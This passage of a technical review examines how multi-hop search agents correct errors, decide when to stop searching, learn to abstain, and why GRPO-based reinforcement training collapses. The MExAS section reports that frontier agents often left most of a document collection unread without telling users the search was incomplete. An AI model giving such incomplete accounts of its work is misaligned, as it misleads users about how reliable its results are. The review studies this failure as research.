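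The replayed mistakes were final answers from memory. A wrong bridge entity chosen in the middle of a search may be harder to correct than these. A passage with the right final answer directly contradicts a wrong one, but a page about Los Angeles doesn't show that the system has chosen the wrong film.

### Thinking again without new evidence

Asking a model to reconsider its answer is cheap, but without new information it may do as much harm as good. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this on 29 open models and three benchmarks. A second attempt lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of the results show how much the starting accuracy matters:

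| | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 (35.0% of them) | 122 (35.0%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19.1% of them) | 159 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their errors. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers. Zhang's formula for the change in accuracy is the same calculation as the break-even point for a checker.

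Reconsidering an answer works best when the model can check it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies often found that self-correction brought no improvement on reasoning tasks. In their own experiments on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, a second attempt removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. On two broader sets of difficult questions, this rate reached 13.25%.

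Both kinds of step occur in the *Parasite* question. A model can easily check whether Los Angeles is on a list of host cities in its context. But if it has misremembered where Bong Joon-ho was born, it can't correct the error by reasoning alone and needs to look at a source again.

### Going back to the right step

Even a system that has detected that its answer is wrong must work out where the mistake began. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In the paper's model, a system makes repeated attempts at a chain of up to n steps. After each failure it marks one step as wrong, which makes that step less likely in the next attempt.

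If the system can identify the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of steps in the chain. If it can find errors only in the second half of the chain, its chance of getting the first step right may not improve until it has failed 2^(n/2) times. For a 20-step chain, that is 1,024 failures.

In the wrong-bridge example, rejecting "Los Angeles, 1984" still leaves 1932 and 2022 to try, while rejecting the 1982 film removes all three at once. With three options at each step, finding errors up to two steps late multiplies the main term in Wolf and colleagues' bound by 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. Occasional false alarms are less serious, as long as the system doesn't keep rejecting the same correct step.

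The theory assumes that a system never resumes a line of thought it has rejected, but real models do. Wolf and colleagues looked for such loops in failed attempts at AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1:

| Model size | Always choosing the likeliest next token | Sampling among likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
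| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Larger models looped less, and so did models that sampled their words with some randomness. The study doesn't report how often successful attempts looped, so it doesn't show how many of these failures the loops caused. The figures also come from mathematics, not retrieval. A search agent would be in a similar loop if it ruled out the 1982 film and then searched for Charles Band again. Chen and colleagues found near-repeated queries that look similar but may have a different cause.

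Some systems have an explicit rule for returning to earlier steps. THOR, for example, retries each hop up to three times before it rewrites the plan. If its first sub-question left out the Palme d'Or, Charles Band and Los Angeles could both pass its checks, and THOR would use its retries on the championships before reconsidering the film. Ling and colleagues report that, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, exact match on MuSiQue fell by 20.1 points when they replaced the planning module with a single model that had no repair mechanism. This change removed planning and repair together, so the value of repair alone is unknown.

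Starting again can fix more failed runs than returning to a suspected error, unless the agent gets specific advice. Liang and colleagues tested this on 213 failed runs by Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, on questions about recent facts. A fresh start fixed 20 of them. Returning to the suspected error fixed 12 with a general instruction to reconsider and 37 with specific advice about what had gone wrong. For a smaller agent, Quest-35B, the same three methods fixed 15, 14 and 31 out of 300.

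The gap between 20 and 12 could be chance, but specific advice clearly helped. Liang and colleagues suggest that a resumed run is still influenced by the reasoning that led to its error, and that starting over avoids this. Another model, GPT-5.5, gave the advice using the fact that the run had failed, but without access to the right answer. An agent in ordinary use doesn't have that information, so it would first need a way to detect that it had failed.

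### Must long chains fail?

The simple model can seem to prove that long chains are hopeless, but the conclusion depends heavily on the error rate. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find the length H at which a system's chance of success falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system that gets 90% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 7 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy that rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a running-total task. By the same calculation, even a 50% chance of doing that requires fewer than one error in 3,000 steps. But the task supplied every fact and exact instructions, so it was much easier than one that requires searching.

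Leading agents answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions, and some may take hundreds of steps. If every step of a 200-step search had to be right, a 91% success rate would require an error rate of about one in 2,100 steps. More probably, the answer doesn't depend on most of those steps. A query that returns nothing takes time but needn't affect the answer. The n in the formula should therefore count the facts that the answer depends on, which may be only three or four, and p should be the chance that the system gets each fact right after all its retries. BrowseComp also makes recovery easier because its answers are easy to check.

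Stronger models seem better at recovering from errors. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) followed agents that had made at least one error while building financial models. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed an error in 50% of these tasks and finished 45% of them correctly. MiniMax M2.5, a weaker model, fixed an error in 47% but finished only 9% correctly. Some of these errors stopped the program with an error message, which makes them easier to notice than a wrong intermediate answer, such as the wrong film.

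Long chains therefore do not necessarily fail, but early errors may still spread in chains like the *Parasite* question, which offer few chances to catch a wrong fact. Nearly all the evidence on such errors in search comes from open models less capable than the leading ones. A direct test would insert the wrong name, Charles Band, into a leading agent's trajectory and count how often the agent goes back to check the film.

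## How does a system know when to stop searching?

After every round, a search system must answer, search again or give up, and it can stop too early or too late. If it stops once it knows that Bong Joon-ho was born in Daegu, it has to guess the year of the championships. If it continues after finding 2011, it spends time and money and fills its context with text about other host cities, which may lead it to change a right answer. *Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors over-confidence and over-retrieval. Under-search and over-search are more neutral names, since a system may also stop early because its budget has run out.

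A system can answer correctly before it has retrieved enough evidence to support its answer. For example, a model that remembers when Daegu hosted the championships can give the right answer before it has searched for the year. Most of the rules below learn from whether the answer was right, because datasets supply right answers, so they can teach a system to stop before the evidence is complete.

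### How often do agents search too long?

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) reports a measurement of over-search in the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent on 200 HotpotQA questions. Whenever the agent was about to search, Luo had a model answer from the text retrieved so far, without showing that answer to the agent. The answer was already right in 143 of 523 cases (27%). The extra searches were merely wasted on 60 questions, but on another ten the agent went on to give a wrong final answer.

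Stopping each search at the best point the agent reached would have raised exact match from 46.5% to 51.5%. Stopping earlier could therefore have fixed only 10 of the agent's 107 wrong answers. The audit covers only the points the agent reached, so it can't show how many of the other 97 needed more searching.

Luo also tested fixed numbers of searches, using the same number for every question. With zero, one, two, three and four searches, exact match was 18.5%, 34.0%, 43.0%, 46.0% and 47.0% respectively. The first search added 15.5 points and the fourth added one.

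### Is another round worth its cost?

A simple rule compares the expected gain from one more round with its cost. Let confidence be the probability that the current answer is right, and suppose a user would give up 0.05 of that probability to avoid another round. If confidence is 0.60 and one more round should raise it to 0.68, the system should continue:

0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08 > 0.05

If the round after that should bring only 0.70, the system should stop:

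0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02 < 0.05

Overconfidence can reverse the first decision. If the system puts its current confidence at 0.65 instead of 0.60, the gain from searching appears to be 0.03 and it stops too early. Overestimating the benefit of searching has the opposite effect. If the system expects 0.75 from the last round instead of 0.70, it continues when it should stop. Adding the same amount to both estimates doesn't change these decisions, because they depend only on the difference, but it would affect a rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence.

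A rule that looks only one round ahead can stop a chain of searches too early. Suppose a model can name Bong as the director of *Parasite* but has no information about the championships. Its chance of guessing the right year among twenty is 0.05. Finding his birthplace would barely raise that chance, so the rule predicts no gain and stops. Two more searches together would bring the chance close to one, for a total penalty of 0.10.

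### Fixed budgets and confidence thresholds

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but three rounds are too few for a four-step chain and too many when the first search finds everything.

A confidence threshold lets the amount of searching vary with the question, provided that confidence tracks whether the answer is right. In *TASR*, Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, and the models gave a 5 in 96.5% of rounds. The gap in probability between the answer's first token and the next most likely token was a better signal. The method uses 100 questions with known answers per model to convert this gap into an estimated chance that the answer is right. It stops searching when that chance is above 25% and the model has given the same answer twice in a row.

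One question asked which 1979 film of a Shakespeare play featured the poet who wrote *Whale Nation*. After one passage, the model answered *Titus Andronicus* with an estimated chance of 30%, so the threshold alone would have stopped it. After the second passage, it changed its answer to *The Tempest*, which was right. It repeated that answer after the third passage and stopped.

Across six combinations of model and dataset, the rule scored 57.4 F1 with an average of 3.13 passages. Always using three passages scored 54.0 and always using five scored 60.5, so the rule made fewer calls than always using five but was less accurate. The retriever ranked the passages once, using the original question, and each round revealed the next passage. The experiment therefore tests when to stop reading down a list, which is an easier problem than deciding when to stop writing new queries.

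### Judging whether the evidence suffices

Another approach uses a second model as a judge. SIM-RAG, the system in *Knowing You Don't Know*, trains a small critic on its own practice runs. After each round, the system proposes an answer with a short explanation. The training label is "accept" if the answer matches the reference and "reject" otherwise. In use, the system searches again each time the critic rejects an answer, until it reaches its limit.

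With GPT-4 writing the queries and answers, SIM-RAG scored 39.8% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 35.7% for plain RAG, and 46.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 28.7%. A critic with 783 million parameters judged GPT-4's answers better than GPT-4 did on both multi-hop datasets, though not on simpler questions. Yang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 accepts too many wrong answers.

The labels don't quite measure whether the evidence suffices. A lucky guess is labeled "accept", while an answer based on a misread page is labeled "reject" even if the page contains everything needed. Another search doesn't address the misreading.

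S2G-RAG, another system of this kind, has its judge list the missing facts as well as decide whether the evidence is enough. For the *Parasite* question, the list might contain only the year Daegu hosted the championships. Luo adapted the idea to Search-R1 with a 2-billion-parameter judge. In an early trial, a judge trained only to decide yes or no cut the average number of searches from 2.6 to 1.4 but lowered exact match by five points. Training on missing facts recovered four of those points, but the average also rose to 2.4 searches, so much of the recovery may have come from stopping less often.

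In the main test, on 800 other questions, a judge trained on more data reduced the number of searches by only 3.7%, and exact match fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. The judge stopped the agent early on 69 questions, and on 27 of them the text retrieved so far did not lead to the right answer. Accuracy fell only slightly because the agent would have got many of those 27 wrong even if it had kept searching. Luo also didn't count the computation needed to run the judge, which could cancel the savings from fewer searches.

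### Estimating the value of another round

Stop-RAG, which Park, Cho and Lee (2025) describe in *Stop-RAG*, estimates the value of stopping now and the value of continuing. It works as follows:

- The state is the question plus all the documents retrieved so far. It leaves out the system's queries and intermediate answers.
- The target for stopping is the average F1 of eight answers generated from that state.
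- The target for continuing is, in its simplest form, the highest such average at any later round.

To collect these targets, Park and colleagues ran every training question for the full ten rounds. Suppose a shorter run of four rounds would score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 if it stopped after each one:

| After round | Target for stopping | Target for continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | continue |
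| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | continue |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | stop |

Because the target covers all later rounds, a search still counts as useful if it helps only once the next search is done. As training proceeds, the method reduces noise in the targets by giving more weight to those that look fewer rounds ahead and use the network's own estimates for the rest. After training, the system stops when the estimated value of stopping exceeds that of continuing by more than a threshold, which Park and colleagues tuned on separate questions.

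The target for continuing depends on which later round turns out best, which no system can know in advance. It therefore probably overstates the value of searching on, though the threshold can correct for some of this. The targets also ignore the resources each search uses, so Stop-RAG learns to stop when more text would harm the answer, but not when the improvement would be too small to justify another search.

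These are the results on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the queries and answers:

| Rule | Average rounds | Gold documents found | Retrieved documents that were gold | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten rounds | 10.0 | 68.2% | 17.4% | 34.5% |
| Model prompted to decide | 7.6 | 64.5% | 31.6% | 34.2% |
| Stop-RAG | 8.6 | 66.5% | 22.2% | 36.8% |

The prompted model avoided more irrelevant text but also missed more evidence. Stop-RAG balanced the two better, which raised its score 2.3 points above that of a fixed budget. It gained 3.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.4 on HotpotQA. A version trained only on which choice was better, not by how much, scored 33.3% on MuSiQue, lower than always running ten rounds.

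Stop-RAG's gains nearly disappeared with CoRAG, whose language model was trained to retrieve repeatedly. Stop-RAG raised CoRAG's score by 0.6 points on MuSiQue and lowered it by 0.3 on HotpotQA. Park and colleagues suggest that CoRAG's training made it less sensitive to distracting text. If so, stopping at the right time matters most for models that are easily distracted.

### Do stopping rules transfer?

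A stopping rule tuned on one system is likely to do badly on another. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 60% of the proposed answers are right, 86% of those it accepts are right. With a weaker retriever or a harder collection, only 20% of the proposed answers might be right, and then only half of those the same judge accepts would be right.

Confidence also varies between models. In Kieback and colleagues' tests, Gemma's raw margins were at least twice as large as those of the other two models, yet its answers from a single passage scored 13 to 17 points lower than theirs. A raw threshold that suited the other models would stop Gemma's search far too early.

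There is less direct evidence. Luo applied SIM-RAG's published critic to Search-R1 on 200 questions, and it made eight answers worse and none better. This trial changed the model, the trajectories and the input format together, so it doesn't identify the cause. Luo's own judge was right in 10 of its 11 decisions to stop on validation questions, but in only 62% on test questions. The threshold may have looked good on the validation questions by luck, since a 95% interval for 10 out of 11 runs from about 59% to almost 100%.

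Kieback and colleagues used one threshold in 32 combinations of model, retriever and collection. They calibrated each model once and kept that calibration when they switched to new collections and from BM25 to dense retrieval. They found no statistically significant loss compared with always using three passages. This suggests that recalibrating matters more for a new model than for a new collection, at least when the system never rewrites its query. A stronger test would change only the retriever while an agent writes its own queries.

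### Why wrong searches run longer

Search trajectories that end in wrong answers tend to be longer than those that end in right ones. *VGR-Searcher* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this on all ten benchmarks it used to test a 9-billion-parameter agent that searches text and images. On BrowseComp-V³, a visual benchmark similar to BrowseComp, wrong trajectories averaged 87.2 turns and right ones 50.7. On the easier MMSearch, the averages were 29.7 and 10.4.

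The extra turns may not have caused the errors, because hard questions take longer and also produce more wrong answers. Suppose an agent spends 20 turns on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then spends 80 turns on each of 100 hard questions and gets 30 right. Its right trajectories average 35 turns and its wrong ones average 72.5, even though right and wrong trajectories within each group are the same length. An agent may also keep searching because it hasn't found the answer.

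After reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues' agent took about 60% more turns, and its average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 68.9%. The gain doesn't prove that longer searches help, because training also changed how the agent wrote queries and read results. To isolate the effect of length, researchers must stop the same search at different points and compare the answers, as Luo and Stop-RAG did. Luo found that extra searches can help on average while making the answers to some questions worse.

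### Learning to say "I don't know"

Sometimes a system can't find the evidence it needs and should say so instead of answering or searching again. Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to teach this. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero reward, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with ReSearch, a search agent trained from the same model. Both were told to admit when they couldn't solve a question. On 80 multi-hop questions, accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25% with training, but the abstention rate fell from 18.75% to 3.65%.

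Rewarding the model for abstaining creates a different problem. If "I don't know" always earns half the reward for a right answer, abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of answering correctly is below 50%. Early in training, that is true of most questions, so the model can learn to abstain before it learns to search.

BAPO therefore pays for abstention only when all of the model's eight attempts at a question fail. It also withholds the payment early in training, unless abstention becomes very rare, and later from questions on which the attempts still produce many different answers. Liu and colleagues tested these restrictions on a 3-billion-parameter model:

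| Reward for abstaining | Abstained | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Always | 53.1% | 30.6% | 62.4% |
| Only when all eight attempts fail | 35.2% | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| Full BAPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 52.8% |

The full method lost almost no correct answers. When the 7-billion-parameter version abstained, an agent trained without the abstention reward also failed the question about 77% of the time, so roughly a quarter of the abstentions may have been unnecessary. The model still answered too readily, and 61% of the answers it gave on MuSiQue were wrong.

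BAPO also rewards knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong, which isn't the same as knowing when the evidence is missing. If the system correctly guesses the year of the Daegu championships in one of its eight attempts, it gets no reward for abstaining in the other seven, even if it never found a page that gives the year.

### When the task is to find everything

Frontier agents also have trouble knowing when to stop, most clearly when a user wants every matching document instead of one answer. An agent can check a single answer against the question, but it can't tell from ten matching documents whether an eleventh exists. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested such searches on ten collections of 4,676 to 290,956 documents, covering law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. About 5% of the documents matched each request.

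The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 64.4% F1. The table shows average results on half of each collection, together with a simple program that had a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document:

| System | Matching documents found | Returned documents that matched | Tokens used, relative to the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 times |
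| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 times |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 times |

The two larger OpenAI models mostly wrote search rules and read only a sample of the documents. They found 80% and 84% of the matches on a tenth of each collection, but only 48% and 53% on the full collections. Opus usually divided the documents among smaller models, and its coverage hardly changed with collection size. The program that read every document found almost as many matches as Opus at about a tenth of the cost.

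On small samples in which half the documents matched, all three agents scored 93% to 94% F1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents find searching much harder than classifying documents. But some of the gap in F1 comes from the difference in the proportion of documents that match. An agent that wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant documents makes few mistakes in a balanced sample, but when only 5% of documents match, it accepts about as many irrelevant documents as relevant ones. The fall in coverage is stronger evidence that searching is harder, because coverage doesn't depend on the proportion of documents that match.

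In 184 of 200 runs, the two OpenAI models did not acknowledge in their final message that the search was incomplete. Opus said that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned some other limitation in 27 more. These tasks don't require chains of facts, so the rates may not apply to multi-hop questions, but the runs show that a frontier agent can leave most of a collection unread without warning the user.

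Researchers can test more directly whether an agent admits failure by making every search return an error, then counting how often the agent reports the problem and how often it answers as if the search had worked. They should also try this with one agent searching and another writing the answer, since the error message may not reach the second agent. An agent that reports an obvious error might still say nothing when a working search returns plausible pages that lack the fact it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, about its alignment tests in general, that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

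## Why is it hard to train a stable search loop?

Search-R1 and many similar agents train with reinforcement learning, which works well at first. But long training runs often collapse, meaning the agent's accuracy drops to almost zero and never recovers. This is partly because the reward depends only on the final answer, while a trajectory may contain both good and bad searches.

### How one reward reaches every step

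The most common training method for these agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same question several times, with some randomness so that the trajectories differ.
2. A program scores each final answer, for example 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The method compares each score with the group's average to give each trajectory an advantage.
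4. Training makes every token the model wrote in an above-average trajectory more likely, and every token it wrote in a below-average one less likely.

If r is a trajectory's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation, the advantage A is:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose an agent attempts the *Parasite* question four times and only the first attempt is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433:

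right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by three instead of four, gives 1.5 and −0.5. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

All the tokens in a trajectory share one advantage. Suppose one of the wrong attempts finds Bong Joon-ho and Daegu, then reads the wrong row in a table of host cities:

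| Step | Sound? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the film's director | yes | −0.58 |
| Search for Bong Joon-ho's birthplace | yes | −0.58 |
| Answer "2013", the year Moscow hosted | no | −0.58 |

The penalty on a sound step is sometimes harmless. If all four attempts begin with the same query, the effects on that query roughly cancel, because 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 is about zero. But suppose the successful attempt guessed 2011 from memory after one search, while the other three looked up Bong's birthplace and then misread the table. The birthplace search now appears only in failed attempts, so training discourages it and encourages the guess.

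Training seems to penalise sound steps often. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* that 44% of the intermediate steps GRPO penalised in a 7-billion-parameter model were probably correct. They counted a step as probably correct if every document it retrieved had also appeared in a trajectory with a correct answer. They checked 100 of these steps by hand and judged 89 helpful.

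### How often training collapses

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, trained Search-R1 ten times and their own system, M-ASK, ten times, both with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a run as collapsed if its score fell to near zero and stayed there:

| Training steps | Search-R1 runs collapsed | M-ASK runs collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 500 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
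| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The difference is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. M-ASK uses one model in five roles to plan, search, summarise the results, update a short record of the reasoning, and answer. It also gives a reward after every search. If a search raises the F1 score of the system's provisional answer from 0.2 to 0.7, the three roles involved in that round each receive 0.5. Without these rewards, M-ASK's average F1 on four multi-hop datasets fell by 15.2 points. That test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the rewards, the roles or the shorter outputs prevented the collapses.

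Chen and colleagues don't say which algorithm their Search-R1 runs used, and the choice affects stability. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared three algorithms with the same prompt and reward. Training often collapsed with GRPO but was stable with PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward, and with REINFORCE, an older method that uses the reward without comparing it with those of a group of attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 43.3% exact match on seven datasets, PPO 42.2% and REINFORCE 43.7%, so GRPO produced a competitive agent despite its instability.

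In Wu and colleagues' runs, a collapsing model first wrote a jumble of letters and symbols, then repeated the same word. Collapse came at step 58 of 205 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, step 292 of 410 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and step 40 of 205 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. These numbers don't form a trend with model size, and a step in one paper may involve more data than a step in another.

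### When right trajectories become less likely

Training should raise the probability that the model assigns to correct trajectories. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that this probability stalled and then fell, even while the agent's reward was rising. In one run, the decline began at about step 60 and steepened at about step 120. The updates then grew so large that training collapsed.

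They attribute the instability to right and wrong trajectories being too similar. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong trajectories retrieved the same documents as the first search in a right one. When training makes a wrong trajectory less likely, it also makes similar text in the right one less likely. Wrong trajectories that already have a low probability cause larger updates, so the damage grows as the model becomes less confident.

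Researchers tested how individual GRPO updates affect correct trajectories by taking a 3-billion-parameter model at several points in training and giving it up to 50 questions. For each question, they sampled eight trajectories, applied one update, measured the change in the probability of the correct trajectories, and restored the model. Between steps 120 and 140, the correct trajectories became less likely on more than half of the questions. This is direct evidence that an update can undermine the behaviour it should reinforce. The questions came from Natural Questions, which is mostly single-hop, so the size of the effect on longer chains is unknown.

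Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update lowers the probability of a turn from a trajectory that was at least average. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 200 without the penalty and at about step 220 with a very small one. It didn't collapse with a penalty 20 times as large. The penalty also stabilised three other Qwen2.5 models that had collapsed within 300 steps without it.

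For the 7-billion-parameter base model, average exact match rose to 48.0%, from 35.0% for Search-R1 trained with GRPO. Search-R1 trained with PPO had already reached 43.1%, so the improvement over its best earlier result is about five points.

### Learning from out-of-date trajectories

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of trajectories, so the model soon differs from the version that generated them. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by an importance weight, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was generated.

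In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO's importance weights can stop a model from recovering. Suppose a token's probability in a correct trajectory has fallen from 0.20 to 0.01. Its importance weight is 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, so training pushes the probability back up with a strength of only 1.73 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09, instead of 1.73 without the weight. GRPO's clipping, which limits the effect of large probability changes, doesn't prevent this because it applies only to increases for tokens in correct trajectories.

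Their method, SAPO, adds a term to the training objective for tokens in above-average trajectories whose probability has fallen:

0.1 × log(importance weight)

The term pushes the probability up with a constant strength of 0.1, no matter how small the weight gets. In the example, the total push roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19.

Li and colleagues tracked a GRPO run in which the weights stayed near 1 at first, then dropped sharply, and the reward deteriorated. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with different versions of the penalty. Average exact match was 38.8% with no penalty, 39.8% with a penalty on every token, 41.7% with a penalty only on tokens whose probability had fallen, and 42.9% when it was further limited to such tokens in above-average trajectories. The 4.1-point gain in this matched comparison is a better estimate than the paper's headline gain of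 10.6 points, which uses Search-R1's published score as the baseline.

If out-of-date trajectories cause the instability, increasing the number of updates per batch should make it worse. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) raised that number from 2 to 32 in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. Qwen3-8B generally got worse, as the explanation predicts, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed no consistent decline.

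SAPO and LLDS are very similar in practice, because both penalise falling probabilities in trajectories that training should reinforce. The success of either method therefore supports both explanations. Deng and colleagues' experiment helps to separate them, because the decline appeared after a single update, before the trajectories were out of date. The decline can therefore start without drift in the weights, though drift may make it harder to reverse.

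### Too many penalties

Wu and colleagues blame an imbalance between penalties and rewards. A wrong trajectory usually still contains ordinary, coherent sentences. If training keeps penalising these sentences without enough reinforcement to compensate, the model may drift away from normal language.

Differences in trajectory length could cause such an imbalance, even though GRPO's advantages add up to zero across the trajectories in a group. Suppose the right trajectory has 150 tokens and each of the three wrong ones has 300. If every token counts equally, the positive advantages total 150 × 1.73 ≈ 260 and the negative ones total 3 × 300 × 0.58 ≈ 520 in magnitude. In Guo and colleagues' tests of VGR-Searcher, trajectories that ended in wrong answers did tend to be longer.

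Wu and colleagues' method, CalibAdv, makes three changes. It supplies the marker that opens each stretch of reasoning, so that the model no longer has to learn to write it. It reduces the penalty on a step in proportion to how many of its documents also appear in right trajectories. If two of a step's three documents do, its penalty falls from −0.58 to −0.19. Finally, it scales up the positive advantages in the last turn until they balance the negative ones. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they added the changes one at a time:

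| Training method | Average F1 | Garbled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 49.2 | training collapsed |
| Marker supplied | 52.6 | 7.4% |
| Smaller penalties for probably correct steps | 56.3 | 6.7% |
| Balanced last turn | 56.7 | 0.0% |

Balancing the last turn removed the garbled text but hardly changed accuracy. In a separate test on the 3-billion-parameter model, exact balance worked best. Weaker positive advantages led to collapse, and stronger ones kept training stable but limited the reward the agent could reach. This supports the imbalance explanation more directly than the higher scores do.

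The smaller penalties helped accuracy most after the marker was in place. Halving every negative advantage gave an average of 55.1, only 1.6 points below the full method, so much of the benefit may come from gentler penalties in general rather than from identifying the right steps.

Wu and colleagues also tested Deng and colleagues' remedy. It prevented collapse in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Llama model, but training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with it did not produce a usable agent. Deng and colleagues had reported good results with Qwen models of that size, so the remedy may be sensitive to details of the training set-up.

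### When not answering costs nothing

Xu and colleagues trained a search agent with PPO and rewarded the F1 score of its answers. The agent stopped answering many questions, so its overall score dropped sharply, but its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same. They attribute the missing answers to the reward, which was zero for both a wrong answer and no answer.

With 0.1 subtracted from the reward if the agent didn't search and another 0.1 if it didn't answer, training became stable, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match rose from 39.1% to 42.9%. Rewarding exact match instead of F1, without penalties, gave 42.2%.

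The equal rewards can't be the whole explanation. An exact-match reward also gives zero in both cases, yet training with it was more stable. In the BAPO experiments, training without a reward for abstention also made abstention rarer. The missing answers may partly result from the instability, since an agent whose writing has broken down can't produce a valid answer. A penalty for not answering could still help on hard questions where every attempt fails, because it gives the agent a reason to answer.

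Xu and colleagues noticed another warning sign. Before some collapses, the model wrote more and more of the markers that open a stretch of reasoning. A prompt that didn't require these markers made training more stable and raised average exact match from 40.3% to 42.2%. Wu and colleagues changed the same marker, which was enough for the 7-billion-parameter model to finish training, although some of its outputs were still garbled.

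These explanations can all be partly right. Penalties on wrong trajectories could lower the probability of right ones, outdated trajectories could make that drop harder to reverse, and a formatting habit or a flaw in the reward could determine how the agent finally fails. To find out which problem comes first, researchers could apply each remedy separately to the same agent, with at least ten runs per remedy, and track all the warning signs.

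### Outcome rewards or process rewards?

Researchers also disagree about whether training should reward only the final answer (an outcome reward) or also score individual steps (a process reward). Deng and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are enough once training is stable. Their stabilised 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.3% exact match, compared with 43.9% for Tree-GRPO, the best step-reward method they listed.

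Process rewards can credit two sound hops even if the third fails. StepSearch does this by comparing the agent's queries with reference queries for each hop. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it scored 29.0 F1 on MuSiQue, against 25.7 for Search-R1, but its average across seven datasets was slightly lower (48.4 against 49.2). It therefore seems to help on some multi-hop questions without improving the agent overall. It also needs reference queries for each hop, which most collections of real questions don't have.

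Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, reward progress instead of similarity to a reference query. They trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 MuSiQue trajectories, with annotations marking the steps that reached a needed sub-question and its answer. This model estimates the probability, f, that a trajectory will end in a right answer. The reward for step t is:

log f(t) − log f(t − 1)

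Suppose f is 10% at the start, 20% once the agent has found Bong and 80% once it has found Daegu. With natural logarithms, the rewards for the two searches are 0.69 and 1.39. If a bad search then lowers f to 20%, the agent loses 1.39, and it regains 1.39 if f returns to 80%. The detour therefore adds nothing to the total reward, which makes the reward harder to exploit.

PiCA also applies a growing penalty from the third search onwards, although some questions need three searches in sequence. An agent trained with only this penalty and the final-answer reward gave shorter and shorter responses, and its performance collapsed after about step 100. The full method, which also includes the progress reward, remained stable.

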